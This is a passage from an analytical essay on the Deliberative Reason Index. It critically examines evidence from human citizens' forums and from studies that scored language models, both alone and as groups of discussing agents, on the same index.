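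A defender could adopt Flechtner's narrower definition, which requires only a shared understanding of how considerations lead to preferences. The index is certainly closer to that idea, but the researcher still has to infer understanding from the answers. *Intersubjective reasoning in political deliberation* says that a shared rationale "implies" a degree of consistency. Consistency doesn't imply a shared rationale, because leaflets, shared habits or plain agreement can also produce it. A persistently low score, from a survey with well-chosen statements, is thus decent evidence that a group lacks a shared understanding, while a high score is weaker evidence that it has one.

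Meta-consensus is only one possible explanation for a high score. To measure it directly, researchers could also ask participants whether each statement should count in the decision, regardless of their own view of it.

### Rival explanations for a rising score

Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that other processes might raise the score, but argue that these are unlikely to explain what they found. Their main argument is that conformity, the most obvious candidate, should lower the score, because people who give in to the group would agree more on preferences without agreeing more on considerations.

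That holds for a group that already agrees as much on preferences as on considerations. Many groups, including the Bloomfield jury, start with less agreement on preferences. Suppose for simplicity that every pair of jurors had started at the jury's averages, 0.45 on considerations and 0.13 on preferences. The gap is 0.32 and the score 0.36. Now suppose that social pressure pulls the rankings together and leaves the considerations alone. The score stays above its starting value until agreement on preferences reaches 0.77. At 0.72, the jury's actual average after deliberation, the score is 0.46. If everyone adopted the same ranking, it would be −0.10. So social pressure can raise the score if it stops short of near-total conformity.

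Niemeyer and colleagues have two better arguments. First, in the scatterplots, pairs who continue to disagree on both considerations and preferences also move towards the 1:1 line, which conformity wouldn't explain. Second, participants answer in private. This removes the crudest kind of conformity, in which people only pretend to agree, but participants may still sincerely come to believe what a respected majority believes.

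The regression results from Bloomfield point the same way, since pressure towards one ranking would not by itself make the remaining differences in rankings follow the differences in considerations. The correlation between the two kinds of difference rose from −0.12 to 0.75, but it depends heavily on two jurors, E and F. After deliberation, they shared a ranking that put stabilising the steep slopes first, while the other ten had broadly similar rankings with closure first or second. In the published rankings, the only pairs with a preference correlation of 0.5 or less were the 20 that joined E or F to one of those ten. The result suggests that the two dissenters had reasons that matched their dissent, but it is hard to conclude much more from it.

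Niemeyer and colleagues say that domination by people with forceful personalities or higher social standing would "likewise suppress" the score. The same reservation applies here, and a dominant participant may also supply the reasons along with the conclusion. If eleven jurors copied the twelfth juror's entire survey, for example, the score would be 1. Recordings of who spoke, who interrupted and whose points the others took up would be better evidence of domination than the index. Scoring the same discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, as proposed, would provide some of that evidence.

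Niemeyer and colleagues concede that giving people information can raise the score somewhat and that its effect is hard to separate from that of deliberation, but they say deliberation has at least as strong an effect. On the plainest reading, up to half of an improvement might come from the briefing. Their Uppsala control group only answered the survey twice, which rules out the effect of time and repetition but not that of learning the facts. Flechtner's summary that the index is robust to information provision is therefore stronger than the source supports. In a design like the New Haven poll's, a DRI survey at the midday interview, when only half the sample had discussed a given topic, would show what discussion adds to the briefing papers.

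In 2007, Niemeyer and Dryzek had considered the related possibility that the jurors had no real opinions at first and gave answers of the kind Converse called "non-attitudes". If that fully explained the low starting score, reasons and rankings should have been unrelated among all pairs before deliberation. To test this, they split the pairs by position. The correlation was 0.26 among Preservationists, 0.18 among the other jurors, and −0.27 for pairs that combined one of each. After deliberation, the mixed pairs reached 0.75. Niemeyer and Dryzek concluded that each camp had its own link between reasons and choices, and that the jury replaced the two with one. The test is ingenious, but the 0.26 comes from 21 pairs and the 0.18 from 10, and pairs that share a juror are not independent. Correlations that small could easily be noise, so non-attitudes may still explain part of the low starting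 score.

The last rival explanation is expert framing, where participants unconsciously take over a way of seeing the issue from the experts who brief them. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that this could raise the score, but think a frame would have to be implausibly comprehensive and persuasive to do so when the group hears several perspectives. They cite James Druckman's finding that competing frames and mixed discussion groups can overcome framing effects, and Sean Westwood's finding that participants in deliberating groups are persuaded most by one another. They also checked for expert influence on the changes in score and found no sign of it. They add that there would be nothing wrong with a group accepting an expert's framework after reflection.

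This seems right for the forums they studied, which had balanced information, facilitators and advocates from different sides. But the formula has no term for any of these features. If an organiser gave a group a one-sided briefing and everyone believed it, their reasons and rankings would align and the score would rise. One could discover this only by looking at who had briefed the group and what they had told it.

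## What raises and lowers the index in real forums

Most of the evidence on the DRI in real groups comes from 19 forums studied by Niemeyer and colleagues, who included every forum for which they had suitable surveys from before and after deliberation. Seventeen were minipublics, and the other two brought together stakeholders, people with a particular interest in the issue. About two-thirds of the forums took place in Australia and the rest in North America, Sweden and Italy, so they are a poor guide to what would happen outside the West. Topics included a bridge in Fremantle, energy policy, genome editing, and biobanks, which store human tissue and data for research.

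The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums, and participants' individual scores rose by 0.113 on average. The table shows nine of the forums and the only two control groups.

| Forum | Score before | Score after | People in the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track jury | −0.07 | 0.49 | 12 of 12 |
| Uppsala, with extra group building | 0.43 | 0.67 | 26 of 27 |
| Uppsala, with a briefing | 0.34 | 0.53 | 22 of 23 |
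| Uppsala control group | 0.40 | 0.28 | 20 of 20 |
| Genome editing jury | 0.34 | 0.47 | 17 of 23 |
| Genome editing control group | 0.43 | 0.45 | 19 of 19 |
| Western Australia biobank, citizens | 0.21 | 0.50 | 10 of 15 |
| Western Australia biobank, stakeholders | 0.33 | 0.27 | 16 of 26 |
| Fremantle bridge | 0.21 | 0.34 | 41 of 165 |
| Australian Citizens' Parliament | 0.14 | 0.02 | 52 of 152 |
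| Valsamoggia | 0.36 | 0.31 | 16 of 16 |

The analysis covers only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated. Three forums account for 298 of the 335 missing people: the Citizens' Parliament, the Fremantle forum, and a group of stakeholders who discussed forests in New Mexico, where the analysis includes 12 of 86 people. Coverage in the other 16 forums is 88%. People who complete a long survey twice are probably more committed than those who don't, so the scores for those three forums may mainly reflect the views of their most committed members.

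Eleven of the 16 rises are statistically significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test for improvement. This probably overstates the evidence, because the test treats individual scores as independent, and one juror's change of mind can change everyone's score.

Niemeyer and colleagues found no significant effect of age, gender or education on the index. They take this as evidence against the view that only a privileged minority can deliberate. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a participant who reasons badly also lowers the scores of those who reason well, which makes differences between them harder to detect.

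### The Bloomfield jury and the Uppsala experiment

The Bloomfield jury started with the lowest score of the 19 forums and gained the most, 0.56. Niemeyer and colleagues think four days of discussion ended the influence of the campaigners' misleading claims, so that the jurors' rankings came to reflect the agreement they already had on considerations.

However, a group with an unusually low first score would tend to score higher the second time even without deliberation, and the jury had no control group. Across the collection, the seven forums that started at 0.25 or lower gained 0.20 on average, and the other twelve gained 0.11. Deliberation may help most where public debate has been worst, or some of the extra gain may be regression to the mean. Niemeyer and colleagues themselves call the jury an extreme case.

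The Uppsala study is better designed. According to Participedia, a public database of participation exercises, participants considered three questions: what the problem was with EU citizens begging on the streets of Uppsala, who was responsible for improving their situation, and what the city should do. Two groups deliberated for three days, while a control group only answered the survey at the same two points. The deliberating groups gained 0.19 and 0.24 on the index, and the control group lost 0.12.

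The comparison favours deliberation, but the control group's score fell by about as much as the average participant gained across the whole collection, even though its twenty members only filled in a survey twice. A change of 0.1 in a single small forum, in either direction, could therefore easily be noise. The only other control group, for the genome editing jury, rose by 0.02 while the jury rose by 0.13. The other 16 forums had no control group, so there is no way to know how their scores would have changed without deliberation.

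### Who writes the rules of discussion

Niemeyer and colleagues expected the start of a forum to matter, so they sorted the forums into five levels of group building, the activities that help participants form trust and agree on how to talk to each other. The averages below are means of the published changes, with each forum counted once.

| Level | What happens at the start | Forums | Average change | Range |
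|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief contact, or straight to the information | 1 | −0.13 | |
| 2 | Formal introductions | 3 | +0.04 | −0.05 to +0.10 |
| 3 | Organisers brief everyone on the norms of deliberation | 4 | +0.13 | +0.06 to +0.19 |
| 4 | Participants work out their own rules | 10 | +0.20 | −0.07 to +0.56 |
| 5 | As level 4, plus mental training such as mindfulness | 1 | +0.24 | |

The reasoning behind the scale is that people who trust each other don't have to suspect each other's motives, and that people feel bound by rules they wrote. Groups that write their own rules come up with the usual deliberative ideals, such as respect and reciprocity, so the difference is that members regard the rules as their own. But people often don't ask someone they trust for arguments, so a very trusting group might examine claims less. Niemeyer and colleagues answer that group building makes people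 willing to listen to unfamiliar views and to adjust their own arguments so that others can assess them.

In their regression, each extra level of group building goes with a score 0.076 higher, the largest effect of any feature of the forums. This estimate comes from 16 forums and 315 people, because the model also needs data on age, gender and education. The model includes each person's scores from both surveys, and as printed it doesn't let group building alter the difference between them. The 0.076 therefore seems to describe how much higher scores were across both surveys in forums with more group building, including the survey taken before discussion began, rather than how much group building raised them. The averages in the table are cruder but address that question more directly, and they rise with every level of group building.

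The pattern depends partly on the Bloomfield jury, without which the average at level 4 drops from 0.20 to 0.16, not far above the 0.13 for a simple briefing. Levels 1 and 5 have one forum each, and the one at level 1, the Australian Citizens' Parliament, is a doubtful case. *Improving deliberative participation* (Felicetti, Niemeyer and Curato, 2015) describes how 150 citizens met in Canberra in February 2009 to ask how Australia's system of government could serve them better. They had more than 50 proposals, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each in small groups, and gave only about 15% of the three days to formal deliberation on them. Felicetti and colleagues thought the organisers had paid so much attention to cohesion and respect that there was too little contest between ideas. That seems inconsistent with minimal group building, though both could be true if the event opened with information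 and worked on cohesion later.

A bigger problem with the Parliament's score is that its remit may not suit this kind of measure. In 2015, Felicetti and colleagues declined to compare the Parliament with another forum on intersubjective consistency because the Parliament's remit was so broad that nobody could draw up meaningful options for participants to rank. The later study still gives the Parliament a DRI. Leaving it out removes the evidence for the bottom level but not the trend across the other four.

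The Uppsala study is the most direct test of whether it matters who writes the rules. *Cultivating a Deliberative Stance* (Jennstål and Niemeyer) describes it as a field experiment run in 2016. Before the discussion, one group did exercises meant to bring out deliberative norms and the other was briefed on the ideals of deliberation. Both then went through the same process. The group that did the exercises gained 0.24 and the briefed group 0.19. The difference of 0.05 is less than half the size of the control group's unexplained drop, and the exercises included mindfulness training, so the cause of any extra gain is unclear. The experiment gives fair support to holding a forum at all, but very little to the idea that rules written by participants work better than rules handed to them.

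Van der Does and Mazepus (2024), in *Does party identification matter for deliberation?*, point out that most evidence linking group bonding to good deliberation comes from forums with facilitators and elaborate rules, so the link might exist only in such forums. They ran a preregistered survey experiment on Polish refugee policy partly to avoid this limitation. All 19 forums scored with the DRI had a facilitator, so group building may well need one.

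### Complexity, time and influence on the decision

Niemeyer and colleagues rated each topic's complexity from 1 to 4, according to how broad the forum's task was, how technical the issue was, and whether it was local or international. Complexity had no significant effect by itself, but it mattered in combination with other features.

In the fullest model, one more level of group building changes the score by −0.081 + 0.061 × complexity. That is −0.02, or almost nothing, for a topic as simple as the Fremantle bridge, rated 1, and 0.13 for a climate forum rated 3.5. This makes sense, because people hardly need a shared way of working to compare a few bridge plans, but they do need one to judge experts' claims about a subject none of them can master alone.

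Niemeyer and colleagues conclude that with enough group building, complexity stops lowering the score. For a forum that advises decision-makers, the most common type in the collection, the coefficients imply that this happens at about level 4.9 of group building. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because no forum in the collection combined a complex topic with the highest level of group building. Only the Uppsala group with mindfulness training was above level 4, and its topic had a complexity of just 1.5. The model also fits six coefficients for features of forums to only 16 forums, so chance could easily affect the estimates.

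Longer forums did not score higher, contrary to what Niemeyer and colleagues expected. But 17 of the 19 forums lasted three to four days, while Fremantle lasted one day and Valsamoggia two. This sample can't show much about whether a weekend is too short or three months would be better.

The remaining feature is decision impact, how closely the forum's conclusions connect to an actual decision. Its five-point scale runs from forums held purely for research to those whose result an authority implements directly. In Niemeyer and colleagues' model, greater impact raises the score for simple topics and lowers it for complex ones. One more level of impact changes the score by 0.377 − 0.127 × complexity, which is a gain of 0.25 for the simplest topics, about zero at a complexity of 3, and a loss beyond that. The gain fits the common assumption that participants try harder when something depends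 on the outcome, and the loss fits the researchers' suspicion that power might tempt people to manoeuvre for the option they already prefer.

The raw changes show the same pattern. Five forums on topics rated 3 or higher for complexity had either no link to a decision or only an unsolicited submission to one, and they gained 0.20 on average. Seven forums on similarly complex topics advised decision-makers directly and gained 0.07. Group building accounts for part of the gap, since all five low-impact forums let participants write their own rules and only four of the seven advisory ones did. Those four gained 0.11. Three of the five low-impact forums belonged to a single project on energy, so the comparison has fewer than twelve independent cases.

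Niemeyer and colleagues illustrate the danger of influence with a forum on climate change. The more committed climate sceptics behaved strategically when decision-makers were in the room, and walked out once they realised that their views would not prevail. The score improved after they left. The example is awkward for the argument because the study gives this forum the lowest rating for decision impact, meaning no connection to formal decision-making. The mere presence of officials may have been enough to set off the behaviour. The score may have improved because the others could reason better without people who were trying to win. But removing the members who disagree most with everyone else can also raise a group's DRI even if nobody left in the room reasons any differently, which few people would call a success for deliberation.

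### Combinations of features

Veri and Niemeyer (2025), in *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, added three Swiss forums on climate protection, in Thalwil, Uster and Winterthur, to the original 19. They say these 22 were all the minipublics in which anyone had measured the DRI by then. They report 427 participants, but their figures for the individual forums add up to 430.

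Veri and Niemeyer measured the change in each forum with Hedges' g, which divides the average rise by the spread of participants' individual scores and corrects for small samples. The mean was 0.89, which researchers usually call a large effect. The rise of 0.113 points in the earlier study looks modest but is consistent with this, because individual scores within a forum tend to lie close together. Fourteen forums improved significantly, five improved but not significantly, two got slightly worse, and one got significantly worse. The last was probably the Australian Citizens' Parliament, which had the largest fall and the most respondents.

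Veri and Niemeyer estimate that 84% of the variation between forums reflects real differences rather than chance, and the standard deviation of the true effects is about 0.78, nearly as large as the mean effect. If the true effects were normally distributed, about one forum in eight would leave its participants' answers less consistent than before.

Veri and Niemeyer used qualitative comparative analysis to study what raises and lowers the index. The method rates how fully each forum fits categories such as "complex" or "long", then searches for combinations of categories that reliably go with a result. A combination's consistency is how reliably forums of that kind show the result, with 1 meaning always. Its coverage is the share of the result that those forums account for.

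| Combination | Result | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay citizens, simple issue, high decision impact | Large gain | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Lay citizens, strong group building, long forum, no vote, low decision impact | Large gain | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Stakeholders, high decision impact | Little or no gain | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Weak group building, short forum, vote, low decision impact | Little or no gain | 1.00 | 0.13 |

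Veri and Niemeyer use the Fremantle bridge as their example of a simple issue with high impact, and suggest that such practical questions attract fewer people with an ideological stake. On harder issues with less direct influence, citizens did well when they had both group building and time, and Veri and Niemeyer argue that neither is enough without the other. They count a forum as "long" if it lasts at least three days, as nearly every forum in the earlier collection did, so the role of time remains uncertain here too.

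These combinations rest on very few cases. Veri and Niemeyer let a combination count even if only one forum showed it. Only two of the original forums consisted of stakeholders, and both advised decision-makers, so the rule about stakeholders just describes those two events. The two combinations that go with little or no gain together account for well under half of that result. Neither fits the Australian Citizens' Parliament, which brought together lay citizens for three days.

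The two stakeholder groups can be compared with citizens who discussed the same topics separately. In Western Australia, the biobank stakeholders included members of support groups for people with genetic conditions. Their score fell by 0.07, while the citizens' score rose by 0.29. In New Mexico, stakeholders such as landowners and government agencies gained 0.08, and the citizens gained 0.13. Veri and Niemeyer think that people with a direct stake concentrate on what affects them and defend it, especially when the decision is real. That is plausible, but both stakeholder groups also began with higher scores than the citizens, so their scores had less room to rise. Somebody living with a genetic condition may also have reasons that the survey leaves out, which would lower her score.

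The evidence on voting has a similar weakness. Veri and Niemeyer argue that people who expect a vote focus on the options and stop explaining their views, whereas writing a joint report forces them to give reasons. But no forum in their collection combined a vote with strong group building, so any harm from voting can't be separated from the harm of a poor start. They acknowledge that they can't say what would happen if a well-prepared group voted.

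The two studies are also less independent than their different methods suggest. Nineteen of the 22 forums are the same, and Niemeyer, who helped invent the index, is an author of both studies. Niemeyer and colleagues have published their data and code, so others can check the calculations. The evidence still lacks forums run and scored by a team that had no part in developing the index.

### The vote in Valsamoggia

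Veri and Niemeyer's main example of damage done by a vote comes from Valsamoggia, an area near Bologna where five municipalities were considering a merger. Felicetti and colleagues describe the case in detail. The local councils wanted the merger, which was due to go to a referendum. In October 2012, the organisers brought together 20 randomly selected residents for an event modelled on Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which a small panel of citizens studies a ballot measure and writes up its findings for voters. The participants spent two days hearing and questioning speakers and a third writing a report. The organisers planned to post the report to every household so that people would understand the arguments better when they voted.

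In an improvised vote during the event, sixteen participants supported the merger, three opposed it and one abstained. The report they wrote was much more guarded. It set out ten major considerations and asked, for example, for a clear plan for how the new council would work. Because of an administrative oversight, the organisers never posted the report to households, and it appeared only on the websites of the councils and some local associations. Supporters of the merger publicised the vote without the participants' reservations. Opponents pointed to the reservations and criticised the whole exercise, and the local media kept covering the question as a simple fight between two camps.

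The participants' DRI fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Felicetti and colleagues think that the vote imposed a yes-or-no logic on people whose views were more qualified, which would fit a fall. They also note that the referendum proposal had already narrowed the choice to accepting or rejecting the merger, that the sample leaned towards the merger and included nobody with one of the main critical outlooks, and that opponents could speak at the event but had no say in organising it. Any of these problems might have kept the score from rising, and a fall of 0.05 among 16 people is well within the change in the Uppsala control group, which had no discussion.

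The example also depends on how one counts the days. Veri and Niemeyer treat Valsamoggia as a short forum, and the earlier study records it as lasting two days, but Felicetti, Niemeyer and colleagues describe a three-day event. If the day spent writing the report counts, Valsamoggia was no shorter than most of the forums that improved, so it is not an example of a short forum harmed by a vote.

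## Language models scored on the same index

Researchers have also given the surveys used with the human groups above to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because several projects propose using them in public deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements of common ground that participants endorsed more than statements by human mediators. *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* recommends running hypothetical deliberations with generated characters, "to support rather than replace human judgment". Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, describe AI agents that deliberate on behalf of individual users, who have limited time to do it themselves. Veri, in *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, proposes building models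 from the outlooks found in citizens' assemblies, to see whether they can stand in for perspectives that a small forum lacks.

A language model can be useful as a mediator without holding a view on the issue, but one that simulates a participant or stands in for a person has to connect considerations with preferences roughly as people do. Researchers can check this with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI).

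### One model among a human group

In 2025 Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri, who also wrote the *deliberr* package, compared 54 models with 526 people from 24 forums. Each model answered the survey for a forum's topic.

The package by Kreia Umbelino and Veri scores each member of a group, so they presumably added the model as another member and scored it on its pairings with each person who had deliberated.

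A model can be added to the example of Alma, Bruno and Carla after their discussion of the Bloomfield Track. It ranks stabilising the slopes first, followed by the gravel upgrade, leaving the road alone, closure and bitumen. Its ranking correlates at −0.1 with Alma's, 0.4 with Bruno's and 0.1 with Carla's. If the model partly agrees with everybody's reasons, its correlation on considerations might be 0.5 with Alma and Bruno and 0.4 with Carla. The gaps between the two correlations are then 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.33, and the model's score is also 0.33. The three people scored 0.80 among themselves.

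Flechtner reports that the people averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. They consistently outperformed 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average. Newer models, larger models, and models that generate intermediate reasoning before they answer did not score systematically higher.

Flechtner takes these results as evidence that many models lack a capacity that people have, but the comparison favours the people. They had spent days hearing evidence and talking to each other, while the models received no briefing or transcript. If these people gained 0.113, the average in Niemeyer and colleagues' forums, they would have averaged roughly 0.23 before deliberating, only 0.05 above the models. The estimate is rough because the two collections of forums differ, but it suggests that much of the people's lead came from attending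 the forums.

The average of 0.18 is also low in absolute terms, within the range that random answers can produce under the printed formula. This doesn't undermine the comparison between people and models, since both answered the same surveys, but it means a typical model's reasons are a poor guide to how its ranking will compare with a given person's.

A low score can also mean that a model reasons differently from the particular people who attended. This matters most when the model stands in for people who were absent. Suppose a model speaks for the people who beg on the streets of Uppsala, and none of them took part in the forum there. It could represent them faithfully and still score low, because it might link reasons to choices in ways the participants did not. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) summarise a later chapter by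 Veri and colleagues that distinguishes internal consistency, which is whether a model holds a coherent view of the common arguments, from reasonableness, which is whether it weighs trade-offs and justifies conclusions as human deliberators do. A faithful stand-in for an absent group would need internal consistency, but might do poorly on reasonableness if the only human deliberators available for comparison had left that group out.

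### Five agents in a discussion

In *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026), Flechtner benchmarked groups of language models that talk to each other. Each group had five agents, all separate instances of a language model acting as individual participants. The agents discussed a topic for two rounds, contributing once per round in random order. Every agent completed the DRI survey before and after the discussion.

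Flechtner compared three conditions. In the first, the agents answered the survey twice without a discussion. In the second, the prompt told them only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. In the third, the prompt also listed norms, such as giving reasons, considering others' perspectives, looking to the common good and not seeking premature consensus. Flechtner ran each condition five times for every combination of 11 model configurations and 12 topics, for a total of 1,980 runs.

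The models, all from late 2025, were GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, some in two variants. Two of the 11 configurations mixed agents from different developers. The topics came from real forums, where 407 people had answered the same surveys.

| Measure | People | Agents prompted with norms |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the talk (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
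| Diversity before discussion | 18.78 | 6.51 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.57 | 6.77 |

The agents' discussion-quality score of 2.94 covers both discussion conditions and comes from AQuA, software that automates the Discourse Quality Index. The human score comes from the Europolis forum on migration, so people and agents discussed different subjects. The difference of 0.04 is about a tenth of the standard deviation among the human contributions, so for practical purposes the agents talked as well as the people did. But Flechtner read the agents' transcripts and found that they rarely defended incompatible positions. When they seemed to diverge, they were usually elaborating different parts of a position they shared.

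The gain of 0.029 is the difference between groups prompted with norms and groups that only answered the survey. Published accounts give different impressions of how reliable it is. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, an abstract on the same runs for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the improvement "small but reliable", with a p-value of 0.005, but adds that the effects are not significant after topic-level correction. Flechtner's later critique, *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports a corrected p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero.

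These figures can all be right because they concern different questions. Running many tests produces some significant results by chance. Flechtner corrected for this with Holm's method, which raises the p-values, multiplying the smallest by the number of tests. Since 0.015 is three times 0.005, the printed value probably corrects for three comparisons between the conditions. Testing the 12 topics one by one would require a much larger correction, and no gain on a single topic is significant after it.

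Flechtner calculated the p-value by shuffling the conditions within each topic, which shows whether the prompt made a difference on these 12 topics. The interval comes from resampling the topics, which shows how far the average might change with a different set. The prompt therefore probably raised the score slightly on the topics tested, but it may not do so on others. The gain was smaller with the plainer prompt, and its corrected p-value was 0.158.

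Flechtner puts the models' gain at about 30% of the human gain. That ratio is very uncertain, since the interval for the human gain runs from 0.026 to 0.196. The two gains are also measured differently: the agents' gain is relative to a control condition, while the people's is a before-and-after change. Scores can shift without any discussion, as they did in the Uppsala control group.

Some details of the design may also have kept the agents' gains small. Ten short contributions are very little discussion compared with three or four days. The second survey showed each agent its earlier answers and asked it to update them, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Flechtner also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so the model always picked the most likely next word.

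The models' gain varied a lot between topics. It was largest, about 0.24, on the Fremantle bridge, where people had gained only 0.13. It was negative on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, although both groups of people who deliberated in Uppsala gained about 0.2. Flechtner concludes that discussion among models works on practical questions and fails where values are in dispute. These three topics fit that conclusion, but it is still a hypothesis because there were only 12 topics and none had a significant result on its own. Flechtner also calls the results for individual topics suggestive.

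### Why the agents start out so similar

Flechtner measured a group's diversity as the average distance between its members' survey answers, with each question as one dimension and all questions put on a common scale. The agents started at about a third of the human level. Their answers then spread out slightly, by 0.26 with the norms in the prompt and 0.37 without them, while people's answers moved closer together by 1.21.

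Much of the low starting diversity comes from the design. In nine of the 11 configurations, the group was five copies of one model answering an identical survey at temperature zero, so much disagreement would have been odd. The two mixed configurations are more informative. Agents from different developers started at about 9.5, still only half the human level. Flechtner attributes this to overlapping training data and similar training methods, which seems the most likely explanation.

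Flechtner describes the agents as reversing the human pattern, in which deliberation brings people's views together. The reversal is slight, an increase of 0.26, or 4% of the starting distance. Agents that begin with nearly the same answers have little room to move closer, and almost any revision an agent makes will move it away from the rest. The instruction not to seek premature consensus can't be the cause, because groups without it spread out slightly more than groups with it.

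### Giving the agents different outlooks

Flechtner ran a pilot of 60 discussions to test whether giving the agents different starting views, instead of the same ones, would help. The pilot used two models and three topics (the Fremantle bridge, Swiss healthcare and energy policy). For each topic, Flechtner sorted the real participants into five clusters by their ratings of the considerations before deliberation. A language model then described each cluster's outlook, using the five statements on which the cluster differed most from the average. In one of the Swiss descriptions, for example, the cluster blames high costs on insurers' profits and drug prices, and wants contributions to depend on income.

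Flechtner accepted a description only if a separate model, given the description alone, identified at least three of the five statements it was based on and got their direction right. This took about six attempts per cluster. Each discussion then had one agent for each outlook.

| Measure | Agents with assigned outlooks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity before discussion | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
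| Change in agreement on preferences | −0.008 | +0.104 |
| Change in DRI | −0.058 | +0.099 |

Diversity rose well past the human level, but the DRI did not improve. It fell by 0.058, which is not statistically significant. Flechtner interprets the middle rows as the reverse of the human pattern. In this interpretation, people adjust their preferences to fit the considerations they share, while the agents adjust their considerations to fit preferences they already hold.

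The figures only partly support this. Agreement on considerations rose about as much among the agents as among the people, but the agents hardly changed their preferences. If the agents had been adjusting their considerations to fit their preferences, the two kinds of agreement should have moved closer together and the DRI should have risen. A simpler description is that the agents accepted more of each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

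The prompt may explain part of that. It included an instruction to "adopt this viewpoint consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", which is close to asking each agent not to change its mind. People at a citizens' assembly receive no such instruction.

Despite the careful clustering, the groups of agents also differed from the human forums. Flechtner built the descriptions from what made each cluster unusual. This probably exaggerated the differences between clusters, which would explain why the agents were more diverse than the real participants. On energy policy, the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but one agent represented each, so one participant's outlook counted as much as that of 14.

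Flechtner calls the pilot diagnostic rather than confirmatory, but also writes that engineering interventions "cannot restore" human diversity. The pilot is too small and too unlike a human forum to support the second claim. A fairer test would leave out the instruction to be consistent and give larger clusters more agents.

### Poor reasoning or prior agreement

A group can gain little on the DRI because its members reason badly together or because they agreed before they began, and researchers cannot tell which from the gain alone. Suppose every pair in a group has a correlation of 0.95 on considerations and 0.90 on preferences. The group starts with a score of 0.90 and would have to reach 0.999 to match the average human gain of 0.099. Flechtner compares gains, and the agents' scores before discussion would show how much room they had to improve.

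Flechtner leans towards prior agreement, and suggests that models arrive already sharing "the meta-consensus human deliberation has to construct". This overstates what the models share. For Dryzek and Niemeyer, meta-consensus includes accepting that values one does not put first are legitimate, but five copies of a model with the same priorities have no differing values to accept. They share a view of the issue, which is closer to ordinary consensus.

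The pilot with assigned outlooks is the best evidence that the agents reasoned poorly, because those agents disagreed at the start and their scores still did not rise. But they had been told to hold on to their viewpoints, which weakens this evidence. The drops in score on Swiss healthcare and begging also count against the idea that the agents simply had no room to improve, though a group that starts near the top has more room to fall than to rise.

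An experiment on a different kind of task shows both problems. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, started with 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason card selection task, a logic puzzle about choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao replaced each person with an agent that started from that person's initial answer.

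In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended with identical answers, compared with 85% of the agent groups in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. When Shao prevented the agents from seeing each other's messages, the rate in chat mode fell from 87% to 31% across all 100 groups, so most of the agreement in that mode came from the exchange. In reasoning mode the rate was still 91%, so those agents were reaching the same answer separately, even though they had started from different people's answers. Their agreement wasn't a sign of accuracy, since 74% of the reasoning groups agreed on a wrong answer after Shao reworded the puzzle so that the familiar solution no longer fitted.

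Shao's puzzle has a correct solution, unlike the questions that minipublics discuss. On a subjective task, Shao reports that the agents converged too little instead, which is closer to what Flechtner found. Chuang et al. report a more positive result for model groups in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, where agents playing Democrats and Republicans became more accurate through discussion, as groups of people do. Their questions were also factual, so the finding doesn't show that models can weigh competing values.

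Whether the shortfall comes from poor reasoning or prior agreement matters little to someone choosing a stand-in for an absent group. A citizens' assembly needs participants with different starting points, and a group of unmodified models doesn't supply them. The cause does matter to a developer, who would need more varied agents to address prior agreement but a different kind of training to address poor reasoning.

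### Who has run the tests

Both DRI studies of language models come from researchers linked to the Centre for Democracy Studies in Aarau, Switzerland (ZDA), where Flechtner and Kreia Umbelino work. Veri and Niemeyer had already tried the index on AI, using the topic of genome editing. In *Triage Against the Machine*, a conference abstract, they write that AI did well on specific matters but "dramatically fails to match human deliberation". ZDA's description of the wider project, also called *Triage against the Machine*, includes among its expected outcomes that models may struggle because they lack social and contextual adaptability. Having a hypothesis is normal, but here the same small circle of researchers developed the index, expected the models to do badly and scored them. Flechtner wrote both the benchmark and the critique that draws policy conclusions from it, so the critique's only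 new evidence about groups is the pilot.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in the benchmark, and their successors seem to have no published DRI scores. Kreia Umbelino and Veri found no tendency for newer models to do better, which is some reason to expect similar scores from the successors, but their data end in 2025. Flechtner limits the claims to off-the-shelf models with standard prompts, and leaves open whether training a model specifically to connect considerations and preferences across several perspectives would change the result.

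## What public consultations on AI behaviour record

Developers can also hold an AI consultation to ask people how a model ought to behave. To check a consultation for intersubjective consistency, researchers need the answers that a DRI survey collects. To check it for meta-consensus, they also need to know which values and beliefs people accept as legitimate.

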